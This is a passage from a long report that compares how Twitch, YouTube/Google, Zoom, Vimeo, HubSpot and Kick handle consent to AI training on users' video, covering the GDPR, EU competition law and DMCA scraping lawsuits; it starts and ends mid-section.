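This reasoning could protect a platform less than a scraper, because a platform knows more about its data. Since 2021 Twitch has let streamers label their channels with tags such as "transgender" or "disabled" to help viewers find them. Amazon could use those tags to exclude the channels from training, but it would then be hard for it to claim that it didn't know where the sensitive data was. LinkedIn has had to do something similar. According to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training*, LinkedIn improved its filters to avoid collecting potentially sensitive material from certain pages and groups, including trade union content.

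If Amazon left out every channel with a "disabled" tag, its captions might work worse for people whose disability affects their speech. Asking those streamers for explicit consent would avoid this problem and would also avoid training on their streams without permission.

The Dutch privacy regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, describes facial images on Twitch as sensitive personal data, in a translation quoted in Malwarebytes' *Twitch wants your content for Amazon AI training* (2026). That is fair in everyday terms, but under the GDPR a picture of a face counts as special-category biometric data only if someone processes it by technical means to identify the person uniquely. Training a video generator on a streamer's face does not necessarily involve such processing. The use of the face may still weigh heavily in the balancing step, since a realistic fake of the streamer is one of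 the harms the board lists.

### The right to object

Anyone whose data a company uses under legitimate interest can object for reasons relating to their own situation, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. The GDPR also requires the company to tell people about this right explicitly, and separately from other information, no later than its first communication with them.

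Twitch users can turn the setting off without giving a reason, which is more than the law requires. The board counts an unconditional right to object as a safeguard that can help a company pass the balancing step, provided people can use it before collection begins. Meta gave its users about six weeks to object beforehand, but Twitch's setting was already on when the company announced it.

| | Meta in the EU, 2025 | Twitch, 2026 |
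|---|---|---|
| Notice | Notifications to all users, in 2024 and again in 2025 | A post on X and a help article; the American plaintiffs allege no email or pop-up |
| Time to refuse before training | About six weeks | None announced |
| Way to refuse | An objection form in the app | A switch in the account settings |
| Alternative to refusing | Making posts private | None for a public stream |
| Safeguards for the data | Removal of identifying details, filters on data and output | None published for Twitch streams |
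| Report to a regulator | Due in October 2025 | None known |

Meta's form takes longer to use than Twitch's switch, but Meta otherwise did more than Twitch. It took most of those extra steps because regulators had objected before the training began. If regulators had seen Twitch's plan in advance, they would probably have asked for at least a direct notice and a waiting period.

Even direct notice has limits, since most of the German users in noyb's survey did not remember Meta's notice. *The Illusion of Choice* (Torraco, 2025) treats differences in people's actual ability to use their rights as a form of inequality, caused partly by differences in literacy and resources. A right to object gives more protection to people who read notifications and understand settings pages.

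### A proposal to settle the question by law

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. One new article would confirm that companies can develop AI on the basis of legitimate interest, unless another law requires consent. They would still have to balance their interest against people's rights, and everyone would have an unconditional right to object. Another change would allow some leftover sensitive data in training sets if companies tried to avoid collecting it and removed what they found, unless removal took disproportionate effort.

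The first change would matter less to Twitch than it seems, because Twitch already offers an unconditional switch and the board already accepts that AI training can be a legitimate interest. The relief for sensitive data would help more, because no company can fully remove such data from millions of hours of speech. *EU Digital Omnibus amendments to GDPR to facilitate AI training*, a critique published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, argues that the amendments fall short of their aim.

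The proposal was still under discussion in spring 2026. On 29 April, Dutch parliamentary rapporteurs met digital rights groups and national regulators to discuss its effects (Staten-Generaal, 2026). The board's July guidelines apply the GDPR as it stands.

### The Dutch warnings and Twitch's position in Europe

The Dutch regulator has been the most outspoken in Europe on this training. In April 2025 it urged people to object if they did not want Meta to use their posts, and questioned whether an opt-out was lawful, according to DutchNews.nl's *Privacy watchdog urges Instagram users about Meta's AI plans* (2025). That September it warned LinkedIn's users that the company would start training on their profiles and posts in November, using material from as far back as 2003. It pointed out that people who had filled in a profile 20 years earlier could not have foreseen this.

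The Dutch regulator warned about Twitch on 20 August 2026, the day Pandiscia sued. It called the plan "very risky" because AI models could expose people's data to online scammers, according to MLex's *Twitch users shouldn't share data for Amazon AI training, Dutch watchdog warns* (2026). It advised users to turn the setting off. According to Malwarebytes' translation, the regulator added that streams often show a private space such as a bedroom, and that Amazon cannot simply remove data once its AI systems have stored it.

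The point about removal is stronger than the one about scammers. A scammer can clone a streamer's voice by recording the stream and doesn't need Amazon's model, though a model that reproduced private details from its training data would make things worse. The difficulty of removal affects everyone who finds the switch late.

The warning is also the best evidence that Twitch turned the setting on for Europeans. Pensler, in *Erstmals Opt-out möglich*, also told German readers of the technology site ComputerBase that it was on by default. The new AI passage in Twitch's privacy notice, as Too Long Didn't Read reproduces it, makes no exception for Europe. The evidence for Britain is weaker. eWEEK's *Twitch AI Training Is On by Default* (2026) cites a BBC News report that the setting is on by default, and no outlet has described a separate British setting. Twitch could still treat Europeans' streams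 differently after collecting them. Minton's remark that privacy rules vary around the world is consistent with that, but the company has not said that it does.

No authority in the EU or Britain appears to have announced a formal case against Twitch, though regulators have opened such cases over AI training. Matheson's *World Data Protection Day 2026* (2026) refers to statutory inquiries by the Irish regulator in this area. One of them, opened in April 2025, concerns X's use of Europeans' posts to train Grok.

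It is less clear which regulator would lead a case against Twitch than it was for Meta or LinkedIn, which both have their European headquarters in Ireland. Twitch's owner, Amazon, has its European headquarters in Luxembourg, so Luxembourg's regulator would probably lead a case against Amazon. But if Twitch makes its decisions about streamers' data in the United States and has no main office in the EU, each national authority, including the Dutch one, could act against it separately. That would allow a quicker response than in Meta's case, but the authorities could reach conflicting decisions.

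A finding that the training was unlawful would not automatically take a model out of service. The EDPB leaves regulators to decide case by case whether to fine a company or order it to delete a dataset or even the model. Much would depend on whether the model still contained personal data. If the chance of getting someone's data out of it, through technical extraction or ordinary queries, was insignificant, the model would count as anonymous and the GDPR would not restrict its later use. Amazon could make that case fairly easily for a model that only transcribes speech, but less easily for one that can generate a streamer's face.

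## YouTube: a choice about outside companies, none about Google

YouTube asks channel owners before letting outside companies train AI on their videos, but not before letting its owner, Google, do so. Channel owners refuse OpenAI and Amazon by default, but they have no way to refuse Google. Minton had policies like Google's in mind when he told streamers that Twitch was unusual in offering an opt-out. YouTube is also the best test of his other argument, that refusing one company achieves little because the rest will scrape the videos anyway.

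### Permission for outside companies

In December 2024, YouTube introduced a setting that lets creators allow outside companies to train AI on their videos, with permission off by default. Peters (2024), in *YouTube is letting creators opt in to allowing third-party AI training*, noted that creators still couldn't opt out of training by Google. The Decoder's *YouTube's new controls let creators decide if AI can train* lists 17 companies that creators could choose from, including Adobe, Anthropic and Microsoft. Creators have since sued seven of the 17 for allegedly scraping YouTube: Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Runway.

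Many videos have more than one rights holder. A travel video might include a song that belongs to a record company, which can claim the video through YouTube's rights management system. YouTube shares such a video with an AI company only if the channel owner and every other rights holder YouTube has identified have allowed that company. If the channel owner allows Adobe and Nvidia, and the record company allows Nvidia and Amazon, only Nvidia can have the video. If one in ten channel owners and one in ten record companies allowed a particular AI company, independently of each other, that company could use only one in 100 of the videos that need permission from both.

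A channel owner can change the setting at any time, though YouTube warns that its public record of permissions may take up to seven days to update. According to Google's *Video trainability*, developers can look up a video's status in that record without logging in and without any limit on the number of requests. Companies can therefore check millions of videos automatically, so those that ignore creators' choices can hardly claim that checking was too difficult.

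Neither Google nor YouTube appears to have published how many creators have given permission. TechRadar's report of "thousands" is the closest thing to a figure, and those creators agreed even though YouTube arranges no payment for them.

### Google's own training

Google's own use of the same videos attracted much less notice at first. In a September 2024 blog post, YouTube described it as a way to "improve the product experience", according to TheWrap's *YouTube Videos Are Being Used to Train Google's AI 'Responsibly'*. Most people seem to have learned of it the following June from CNBC's *Creators say they didn't know Google uses YouTube to train AI* (2025), which reported that Google was training its main family of AI models, Gemini, and its video and sound generator, Veo 3. Google confirmed that it trains on YouTube videos but said it uses only a subset and honours specific agreements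 with creators and media companies. From those agreements, it seems that a large company can negotiate limits but an ordinary channel owner has to accept the standard terms.

"Only a subset" could still be a very large amount of video, because YouTube had about 20 billion videos. One per cent would be 200 million videos, or about 33 million hours assuming an average length of ten minutes. That is nearly as much as the raw video NVIDIA gathered for its generator.

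The same arithmetic weakens any claim that asking for consent would leave Google with too little video. Twitch deletes most recordings within weeks, so Amazon would have to wait for volunteers to produce new ones. YouTube keeps videos for years, and Google would have its 33 million hours immediately if the owners of 1% of them agreed. The volunteers might still be unrepresentative, but with 200 million videos to choose from, Google could correct for many of the differences.

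Google has reasons to treat itself differently from outside companies. It hosts the videos for free and shares advertising revenue with many creators. It can also supervise its own models, but it can't control what another company does with a file. These are good reasons for a creator to say yes to Google, but they don't explain why Google shouldn't ask. Some creators may mind Google's training more than Adobe's, because people can post videos made with Veo on YouTube, where those videos compete for the same viewers.

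### The European competition investigation

On 9 December 2025 the European Commission opened a formal competition investigation into Google's use of other people's content for AI. Chan (2025) reported the opening for the Associated Press in *Google illegally scraped the web to fix its AI problems*. The Commission is examining whether Google has abused a dominant position, and the case covers publishers' websites as well as YouTube. The balancing test that Meta had to pass does not directly apply, because it belongs to data protection law.

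The European Commission's *Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google* sets out two concerns about YouTube. One is that people cannot upload videos without allowing Google to train generative AI on them, and that Google does not pay them for this use. (The announcement says more broadly that Google does not pay YouTube creators for their content, but this presumably doesn't refer to advertising revenue.) The other is that YouTube's policies bar rival AI developers from training on the same videos, which may give Google an unfair advantage.

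The law firm Macfarlanes, in *AI tools under the antitrust spotlight*, regards the complaint about rivals as well established in competition law and the complaint about unfair terms as more novel. Creators would probably benefit more if the Commission pursued the complaint about unfair terms. Google could remove its advantage over rivals by letting them all train on YouTube, which would leave creators with even less control than they have now. If Google instead let creators refuse to have their videos used for training, it would meet their complaint and also give up part of its advantage.

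Creators can use the setting to let rivals train on their videos, so Google can fairly reply that it does not bar rivals completely. But a rival has to wait for each creator to find the setting, while Google can use any upload it likes.

The investigation was still open on 31 October 2026, when Rijo (2026), in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*, reported that French publishers were adding evidence to it. The Commission has no deadline, and Google could face a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue or an order to change its practices. The Commission's visible work in recent months has concerned search. In September it sent publishers a questionnaire about a new way to opt out of Google's AI search features. According to The News International's *EU antitrust regulators Quiz Publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026), it was checking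 whether publishers who opt out risk becoming less visible. The Commission has announced nothing new about YouTube, where creators still have no setting to opt out of Google's own AI training.

### What outsiders have copied

Outside companies have copied YouTube videos to train AI. According to Net Influencer, the news organisation Proof News found that Anthropic, Nvidia, Apple and Salesforce had used the subtitles of 173,536 videos from more than 48,000 channels. The dataset contained only text, but the words were still the creators' work. AI Law Wiki's *Ted Entertainment Sues OpenAI Apple Amazon DMCA 2026* (2026) describes Panda-70M, a larger collection of 70 million YouTube clips released by Snap, the company behind Snapchat. Amazon's VidLA used 20 million YouTube videos.

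These datasets are large, but each covers a small share of YouTube's 20 billion videos. The subtitle dataset covers less than 0.001%, VidLA's covers 0.1%, and Panda-70M would cover 0.35% even if every clip came from a different video. Companies rarely disclose their training data, so the real share is surely higher, perhaps much higher, but the public record doesn't show that outsiders have taken everything. A person with 40 viewers is also much less likely to appear in a dataset than very popular creators such as MrBeast and PewDiePie, who were both in the subtitle dataset.

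### The creators' lawsuits

Ted Entertainment, the company behind the YouTube channels h3h3 Productions and H3 Podcast Highlights, has led most of the legal response. It and two golf channels have filed seven proposed class actions, against Meta, Nvidia, ByteDance, Snap, Amazon, OpenAI and Apple. The *Class Action Complaint* against Amazon alleges that Amazon bypassed YouTube's technical protections to scrape "millions of copyrighted videos" for its video generator, Nova Reel.

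The plaintiffs are suing under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), an American law that forbids breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, rather than for copyright infringement. Most courts don't require the owner to have registered the work before bringing a DMCA claim of this kind, which matters for people who upload hundreds of videos and register none. Suing under the DMCA may also let the plaintiffs avoid a dispute over fair use. The law sets damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If a court treated each video as a separate act, a company that had copied a million videos would owe at least $200 million.

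The central dispute is whether YouTube has a lock at all, since anyone can watch most of its videos for free. Saylor (2026), the judge in a case that record companies brought against the music generator Suno, summarises how the protection is said to work. Viewers can see the address of the page with the player, but YouTube hides the separate address of the video file with a "rolling cipher", a form of encryption that changes periodically. Free tools such as YT-DLP can work out the hidden address and download the file.

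American law forbids breaking a digital lock that controls access to a work. If the lock only prevents copying, the law forbids selling tools to break it but not breaking it, as Loeb & Loeb's *UMG Records v. Uncharted Labs Inc* (2026) explains. An AI company can therefore argue that a viewer already has access to a YouTube video, so the cipher prevents only copying and the creators have no claim. According to Law360's *Apple Says YouTube AI Scraping Suit Fails Under DMCA*, Apple told the court that the creators were suing under the wrong part of the law, presumably because of this distinction. The creators can answer that watching a video in a player and obtaining the file are different kinds of access.

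Judges have so far let the creators' version of the claim proceed. The first recent ruling came in January 2026, in a dispute between two YouTubers over clips in a reaction video. Slashdot's *Court Rules That Ripping YouTube Clips Can Violate the DMCA* reports that the judge accepted the cipher as an access control even though the public could watch the videos freely. In April, *Order and Opinion Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (Hellerstein, 2026) let record companies pursue a similar claim against the music generator Udio.

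Lawsuits over AI video followed, and the table gives the latest reported step in seven of them. The sources for the rulings are three MediaPost articles from 2026, *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle*, *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* and *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping*, and Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*. The dates for the undecided cases come from Ted Entertainment's *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Class Action Complaint* (2026), a motion by Amazon (2026) and Nvidia's *Notice of Motion and Motion to Dismiss* (2026).

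| Company | Court | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| Snap | California | Judge let the case proceed, 19 August 2026 |
| ByteDance | California | Judge let the case proceed, 2 October 2026 |
| Apple | California | Judge let the case proceed, 9 October 2026 |
| Runway | New York | Judge let the case proceed, by early November 2026 |
| OpenAI | California | Hearing on dismissal set for 17 December 2026 |
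| Amazon | Washington State | Second request for dismissal filed 28 July 2026; no ruling reported |
| Nvidia | California | Hearing on dismissal set for 28 May 2026; no ruling reported |

Four rulings in creators' favor are a good sign for them, but all came before either side had to prove anything. In the ByteDance case, for example, the judge found it plausible that the company had harmed the creators and had got past at least some of YouTube's protections, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*. Chambers' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims* notes that courts have put off a final decision about the cipher. It also reports that Yout, a service for saving online videos, argued on appeal in an older case that a missing download button is not a lock, that the lower court had confused access with copying, and that the court's reasoning would threaten many useful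 tools. The last objection deserves some weight, because journalists, teachers and archivists use the same software as AI companies.

The other difficulty is proving that a company used particular videos. Law360's *Amazon Says YouTubers' DMCA Suit Rests On 'Guesswork'* reported that Amazon called the allegations against it "entirely speculative" because the creators had not linked the company to particular datasets. VidLA gives the allegations some support, but it was a research project, and nobody outside Amazon can say whether the same videos were used to train Nova Reel. Pandiscia has the same problem with his claim about Twitch streams.

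Creators could not bring this kind of claim against Google, the company with the easiest access to their videos. The law punishes people who bypass technical protections, and Google controls the ones on YouTube. The law therefore gives creators a possible remedy only against other companies.

### What a platform can do about scraping

A platform can make scraping slower and more expensive by limiting how many videos one visitor may download, looking for visitors that behave like software, making them solve a puzzle, or requiring an account. These measures can also have legal force. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) describes a ruling that systems for keeping out bots can count as access controls even when people may read the same material. In that case, Reddit was trying to stop companies from scraping its users' posts from Google's search results.

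A request not to scrape has much less force. In December 2025 a New York judge held that OpenAI's disregard of a website's robots.txt was not circumvention. Sookman (2025), in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*, calls this the first such ruling in AI copyright litigation. The judge also confirmed earlier opinions that federal copyright law overrides claims for unjust enrichment from training language models, which weakens Pandiscia's unjust enrichment claim.

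A platform can also have a weak legal case against scrapers, because its users own most of the videos. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed X's claims against Bright Data, a scraping company, partly because X was trying to control the copying of posts in which it held no copyright.

No platform can completely stop scraping while letting strangers watch, because each viewer's device has to receive playable video, and software can record whatever appears on the screen. Scraping is slightly easier to limit on a live platform, since a scraper who misses a broadcast may have only a week or two to find the recording. But requiring a login and a CAPTCHA before every stream would drive viewers away, which would hurt both the platform and its streamers.

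### Reserving a video under European copyright law

European copyright law also has an opt-out system. A 2019 directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining (analysing it automatically to find patterns), unless the rights holder has expressly reserved that right. For material on the public internet, the reservation should be machine-readable. A rights holder who has made a reservation can require commercial developers to get permission first. Research organisations and museums may mine works for scientific purposes regardless of reservations. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and respecting reservations.

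A creator on YouTube cannot easily make a machine-readable opt-out. YouTube controls the site's robots.txt, and a sentence in a video's description may not count, since courts in Hamburg disagreed in 2024 and 2025 about whether ordinary written language is machine-readable. The public record of training permissions looks more promising, because it lists the permissions for each video separately in a form that software can check.

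However, YouTube enters "no" in that record for every creator who has never changed the setting. A developer could argue that such a creator has not expressly reserved any rights, because YouTube chose the answer for her. The creator can fairly reply that she uploaded the video to a site whose terms forbid scraping, and that a developer who had to break a cipher did not have lawful access. A European creator who strongly objects to AI training should still state her objection explicitly, in as many machine-readable places as she can.

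Reserving rights against data mining does not stop Google from training on a creator's video if Google relies on the permission in YouTube's terms. The creator grants that permission by uploading the video, and the law on data mining is for people who don't have permission.

### Does scraping make consent pointless?

The lawsuits give some support to Minton's argument about scraping, but other companies' copying does not excuse a platform from asking. If 20 companies have copied a streamer's videos without permission, she has a grievance against each of them and has still not agreed to anything. If her own platform does the same, it profits from her work as they did, but unlike them, it could have asked her.

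YouTube's conduct also counts against the argument. The company forbids scraping, hides the addresses of its files and tells outsiders to get the creator's permission. It would have little reason to do this if outsiders could get everything anyway. The Commission's concern about rivals also makes sense only if Google has better access than they do, which it very probably does. Google has the complete files as people uploaded them, while a scraper gets compressed copies of whatever it manages to download. Google also knows which moments viewers replay and where they stop watching.

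Defenders of the platforms have a better argument: a refusal gives little protection if other companies ignore it. If a streamer fears that someone will generate a copy of her voice, one capable model is enough, and it hardly matters who trained it. If each of 20 companies independently had a 30% chance of having scraped her videos, the chance that at least one had them would be 1 − 0.7^20, or 99.9%. Her risk would be almost the same even if her own platform fully honoured her refusal.

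The result depends heavily on the 30% figure. For someone with a small audience, the chance might be nearer 1% for each company, which lowers the chance that at least one has her videos to 18%. That chance would be lower still if the companies share datasets, as they often do, because they would tend to have copied the same people. If her platform trains on every channel without asking, her risk rises from 18% or less to 100%. The reply is therefore weakest for small streamers, who are the large majority on any platform.

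It is close to right for famous creators, whose videos are probably in several datasets already. Those who mainly fear imitation would gain more from rules about what a model may generate than from any setting that controls training. But other creators may refuse because they don't want to work for Google without pay. If Google let them opt out, that would fully resolve their objection, whatever other companies had scraped.

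## Zoom and Vimeo: video services that promised to ask or not to train

Minton told streamers that almost every content service trains AI by default, but at least two video services say they do not. Zoom has said since August 2023 that it does not train AI on what people say or show in video meetings. Vimeo, which hosts recorded and live video, promised in 2024 not to let anyone train generative AI on its users' videos without those users' explicit consent. However, Zoom made its promise only after a protest, and Vimeo has since changed owners.

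### Zoom's terms before and after the protest

In March 2023 Zoom rewrote section 10 of its online terms. The new clause 10.4, reproduced in ISACA's *Lessons learned from a controversial terms of service update*, gave Zoom a perpetual, worldwide licence to "Customer Content". Customer Content included the data, files and documents customers supplied, according to Futurum Group's *Zoom’s Changes Cause Confusion on When Data Is Used To Train AI*. The clause let Zoom use this content for purposes that included AI training (Mozilla Foundation, 2023).

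The change drew little attention until August, when the technology site Stack Diary reported it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) wrote that there was no clear way to opt out, and that people were especially worried about therapy sessions and legal matters. Zoom replied on 7 August that it was not training on customers' calls. It said it had wanted to offer extras such as meeting recordings without questions about usage rights. That would explain why Zoom wanted a licence to copy and store recordings, but not why the licence mentioned machine learning.

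Four days later the company changed its promise again, as Zoom (2023) explains in an edited version of its blog post.

| Date | Zoom's wording | Whose permission Zoom needed |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Licence for purposes including "machine learning, artificial intelligence, training, testing" | None beyond acceptance of the terms |
| 7 August 2023 | No training on audio, video or chat "without customer consent" | The customer's |
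| 11 August 2023 | No use of audio, video, chat, screen sharing, attachments or similar content "to train Zoom’s or third-party artificial intelligence models" | Not applicable, because Zoom ruled the training out |

SiliconANGLE's *Zoom clarifies its AI data collection practices* (2023) reported that the March permission did not cover video, audio or chat. That matches what Zoom said it was doing, but the clause Mozilla quoted allowed much more. Nobody has shown that Zoom used the wider permission.

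The 7 August version was an opt-in promise, but the "customer" who could opt in usually did not include everyone on the call. Account owners and administrators decide whether to turn on Zoom's AI features, and the other participants only see a notice. Constellation Research's *Zoom's customer data terms for training AI may be just the beginning* (2023) described a consent form for training that customers would have to sign if they enabled those features. If that description is right, a therapist who wanted automatic meeting summaries could have agreed to training on a patient's voice. The patient could have left the call, but that is a poor substitute for being able to refuse. The therapist's agreement would not have been entirely free either if the summaries depended on it.

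Zoom's pledge to schools and hospitals had the same weakness. Washington State University's *Zoom Terms of Service Explained* quotes Zoom as promising not to train on education records or health information "without your consent". Zoom was addressing its institutional customers, so "your consent" meant the university's, not the student's.

Zoom's final promise solved this problem by ruling out the training altogether, so a host could no longer consent on behalf of guests. This makes it better for guests than an opt-in system.

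The promise still has limits. It covers what people communicate, but not "service generated data", such as telemetry and diagnostics, which Zoom had said on 7 August it could use for training. It also does not stop Zoom from using AI to summarise meetings. And Zoom can change its online terms again, as it did in March 2023, a change the public did not notice for about five months. Large companies, schools and healthcare providers that buy directly from Zoom have separate contracts, which changes to the online terms do not affect. The August 2023 post was still on Zoom's website in January 2026.

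### Vimeo's promise and its new owner

Vimeo consulted its users before it announced a policy. In April 2024 its chief executive, Philip Moyer, wrote in *A note on AI from our new CEO* that the company had not trained any generative models on the videos it hosted. He announced a survey asking users whether they preferred opt-in or opt-out, and how Vimeo should treat public, private and freely distributed videos.

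Moyer published the policy on 29 May. Vimeo would not allow generative AI training on hosted videos "without your explicit consent, even if you use our free offerings", according to PetaPixel's *Vimeo Sides With Creators, Will Not Allow AI Companies to Scrape Content* (2024). The policy also prohibited unauthorised scraping. PetaPixel described this as saying no to AI, which is an overstatement because Vimeo sells AI features that write captions, summarise videos and translate speech.

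Those features send some user material to other companies. Vimeo (2025) says it sends audio to Google and the transcription company Rev for transcripts, audio to ElevenLabs for translation, and text transcripts to Microsoft. Vimeo also says that it does not let third parties train generative models on users' videos, and that these suppliers may use the data only to provide the service and check for misuse. Users cannot see what happens to an audio file after it leaves Vimeo, so they have to trust the suppliers to comply.

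Vimeo's content licence supports the promise. It lists what Vimeo may do with a video, such as streaming it, converting it to other formats, making thumbnails and generating captions, but the list does not include training a model (Vimeo, 2024). The licence also ends when the user deletes the video, although Vimeo may keep archival copies for a limited time or for legal reasons. These narrow terms would make it much harder for Vimeo than for Twitch to argue that its users had already agreed to training.

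However, Vimeo's users would find it harder to sue together. The terms require most disputes to go to individual arbitration and rule out class actions, unless the user opts out of arbitration within 30 days. If Vimeo trained on users' videos without asking, most users would have to bring their claims individually, and few would do so.

The software company Bending Spoons then bought Vimeo. In January 2026 it laid off much of Vimeo's staff, according to PetaPixel's *Almost All of Vimeo Staff Laid Off After Acquisition by Bending Spoons* (2026). Videomaker's *Vimeo owner Bending Spoons files for $20 billion Nasdaq IPO* reported that a majority of employees lost their jobs, including the entire video team.

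Many of the people who worked at Vimeo when it made its AI promise have since left, but the wording in its help centre was unchanged in February 2026, including the reference to free accounts. An archived copy of Vimeo's terms from August 2026 was still the July 2024 version, with no mention of training in the licence.

But Vimeo's new owner, Bending Spoons, has more reason than the old one to want the videos. When it announced its plan to go public, it listed "proprietary data" among the things that drive its performance and said AI was often central to its plans for the businesses it buys. Its prospectus, quoted in heise online's *AOL + Vimeo* (2026), says the business depends partly on "our ability to develop and use AI effectively". None of these statements says that Bending Spoons will train on Vimeo's videos, and "proprietary data" could mean ordinary business records, such as which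 prices sell best.

Vimeo's *Privacy Policy* (2025) lets Vimeo share users' data with affiliates "to the extent necessary to provide you with the services ordered". This limit may be the best protection against Vimeo's new owner, Bending Spoons, because giving videos to another Bending Spoons business to train a model would not fit that description. Twitch's new licence, by contrast, extends Twitch's rights to its affiliates' business.

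The policy is less reassuring about changes. Vimeo promises only "reasonable efforts" to make a buyer comply with the policy if the company is sold. It would notify registered users, by email or another method, if it materially weakened the privacy policy. Vimeo can change its terms, which contain the content licence, by posting a new version, and users accept the new terms by continuing to use the site. Anyone relying on the 2024 promise would need to keep checking that it is still there.

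### Why they could afford it

Zoom and Vimeo sell their services to many of the people whose video they handle. In a 2023 filing to California's attorney general, Vimeo reported that it had no advertising revenue. The company therefore loses a subscription when a customer cancels over AI training, while the training would bring in money only if it improved a product or another company paid for the data.

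Business customers also have secrets and legal duties. Washington State University has a "business associate agreement" with Zoom, the contract American law requires when a supplier handles protected health information. A university or hospital must consider its legal duties, not just its preferences, when deciding whether to allow training on such material, and its lawyers are likely to read new terms more carefully than an individual streamer would.

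Vimeo gives up relatively little by not training on users' videos because it buys much of its AI from other companies. Zoom probably gives up more because it has its own models. Neither company belonged to a developer of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, when it made its promise. Amazon, by contrast, can use Twitch's streams in a business much larger than Twitch.

HubSpot, which sells customer relationship software, shows how quickly a company may back down when its users are paying customers. On 1 July 2026 it announced new terms for a tool that would find sales leads for its customers. HubSpot would pool business contact details from customers' accounts unless they switched this off. Some customers threatened on LinkedIn to switch suppliers, according to The Next Web's *HubSpot tried to feed its AI with customer data*. On 5 July HubSpot withdrew the terms, apologised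 and promised that any future version would be opt-in.

The Information attributed the reversal partly to the leverage that business customers now have over software companies. HubSpot's shares had fallen 75% since early 2025, and some large customers of such companies had negotiated shorter contracts. HubSpot had also emailed customers about the plan roughly five weeks before the tool was due to launch, so they could object before it started. PPC Land's *HubSpot kills contact discovery terms after customer backlash* (2026) noted that a forum thread asking HubSpot to explain the new terms had only six participants. Most of the protest was elsewhere. Still, a far larger forum protest at Twitch did not change the default there.

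HubSpot's retreat was narrower than some coverage suggested. The dispute was mainly about sharing contact details between customers. PPC Land reports that HubSpot did not change the separate setting that controls whether it trains its AI models on a customer's data, so customers who don't want this still have to opt out.

Having paying customers therefore doesn't guarantee that a company will ask before training on their data. Zoom had paying customers in March 2023 when it gave itself the right to train, and so did HubSpot when it switched on data sharing. Customers seem to have more influence once they notice such a change and press the company to reverse it. Vimeo is the better example of a company that set limits before a scandal, though one case isn't enough to tell whether its business model or its management was the reason.

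These companies also don't disprove Minton's claim that nobody would opt in. Zoom stopped asking users for consent to train on their data, and Vimeo has not announced a programme to ask for it. Their examples show that a video service can operate without training on users' data, but not how much data users would volunteer.

### A free streaming site under the same pressure

Most people who stream on Twitch pay nothing for hosting, and the company earns its money from advertisers and viewers. Streamers still have some leverage because viewers come to watch them, but popular streamers have much more of it than small ones. A famous streamer who leaves can take thousands of viewers along. Someone with five viewers may cost more to host than they bring in, so their departure would barely affect Twitch. Small streamers would have to leave in large numbers, or popular ones would have to leave on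 their behalf, to put Twitch under the kind of pressure HubSpot felt.

Vimeo's promise covers free accounts, which shows that a company can protect users who don't pay. But free accounts also let people try Vimeo before paying, and subscriptions can cover their cost. That arrangement may be harder to sustain under Bending Spoons, which reported more than 9 million paying customers and over 500 million monthly users across all its businesses in March 2026. If the two figures count people in the same way, fewer than 2% of its users were paying.

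Kick, a newer live-streaming site that competes directly with Twitch, is a closer comparison. It does not appear to have published any policy on AI training. Its terms, as archived by ConductAtlas, give it a licence to users' content, including their "name, voice, and/or likeness", for its own business and that of its affiliates. That is about as broad as the wording Twitch adopted in August 2026. ConductAtlas' *Kick Terms of Service* describes the licence as permanent and irrevocable, even after a user deletes the content or leaves. The only change ConductAtlas had detected in the terms by October 2026 was a new support address.

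There is no evidence that Kick trains AI on streams or sells them to companies that do. But a streamer who moved there to avoid training would lose Twitch's opt-out without getting a promise from Kick not to train on their streams.

Kick also needs money. Mundia (2026), in *Kick faces backlash over ads, Eddie Craven responds*, reported that the site had begun testing advertisements and that many popular streamers had criticised them. Selling access to recordings could appeal to Kick because, unlike advertisements, it would not interrupt anyone's stream. But Kick also has a commercial reason to promise not to train on streamers' video, since it could advertise that promise to streamers who are angry with Twitch. It has apparently not done so, which suggests that it doubts many would move for that reason or that it wants to keep the option of using their video.

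## Paying people for video

AI developers that don't own a video platform have to scrape footage, film it or buy it. Buying requires the seller's agreement, and the prices give some idea of what video is worth. *YouTubers are selling their unused video footage to AI companies* (2025), a Bloomberg article that ran in The Star, reports that OpenAI, Google, the AI video company Moonvalley and several others were paying hundreds of creators in total for unpublished videos.

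### The market for unused footage

Some creators shoot hundreds of hours a year that never go online. Developers value this footage because competitors can't scrape it. In early 2025 most of it sold for $1 to $2 a minute, while high-resolution video, drone footage and 3D animation sold for up to $4. That March, Italy Meets Hollywood's *How Creators Are Licensing Their Content to Train AI* (2025) put the top rate at $6. It also reported that buyers wanted large collections, for example at least 1,000 hours, on varied subjects, and were less interested in footage of people talking to the camera, except for training video avatars.

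Few developers want to negotiate with hundreds of individual sellers, so intermediaries such as Troveo and Calliope Networks collect footage from many creators and license it in bulk. Troveo had paid creators more than $5 million by January 2025. At $1 to $2 a minute, that would cover 42,000 to 83,000 hours of video. If five million Twitch streamers each broadcast 10 hours a month, together they produce about that much every hour. The market was therefore tiny compared with the supply of video. Neither developers nor intermediaries appear to have published newer prices.

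The contracts give sellers some control over how a developer uses their footage. Andrew Graham of Creative Artists Agency, which had more than a dozen clients in talks with AI companies, told Bloomberg that most deals forbid the developer to make a digital replica of the creator, copy exact scenes from their channel or use the footage in ways that could harm their reputation. A seller can therefore agree to training without agreeing to be imitated, a choice Twitch's switch doesn't offer. A ban on replicas is also easier to enforce than a limit on training, because the creator may see a replica, whereas a dataset stays on the developer's servers. But Graham was describing deals for clients of one of the largest talent agencies, and someone who sends a hard drive to an intermediary may have to accept the standard contract.

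### What 1,000 hours would earn

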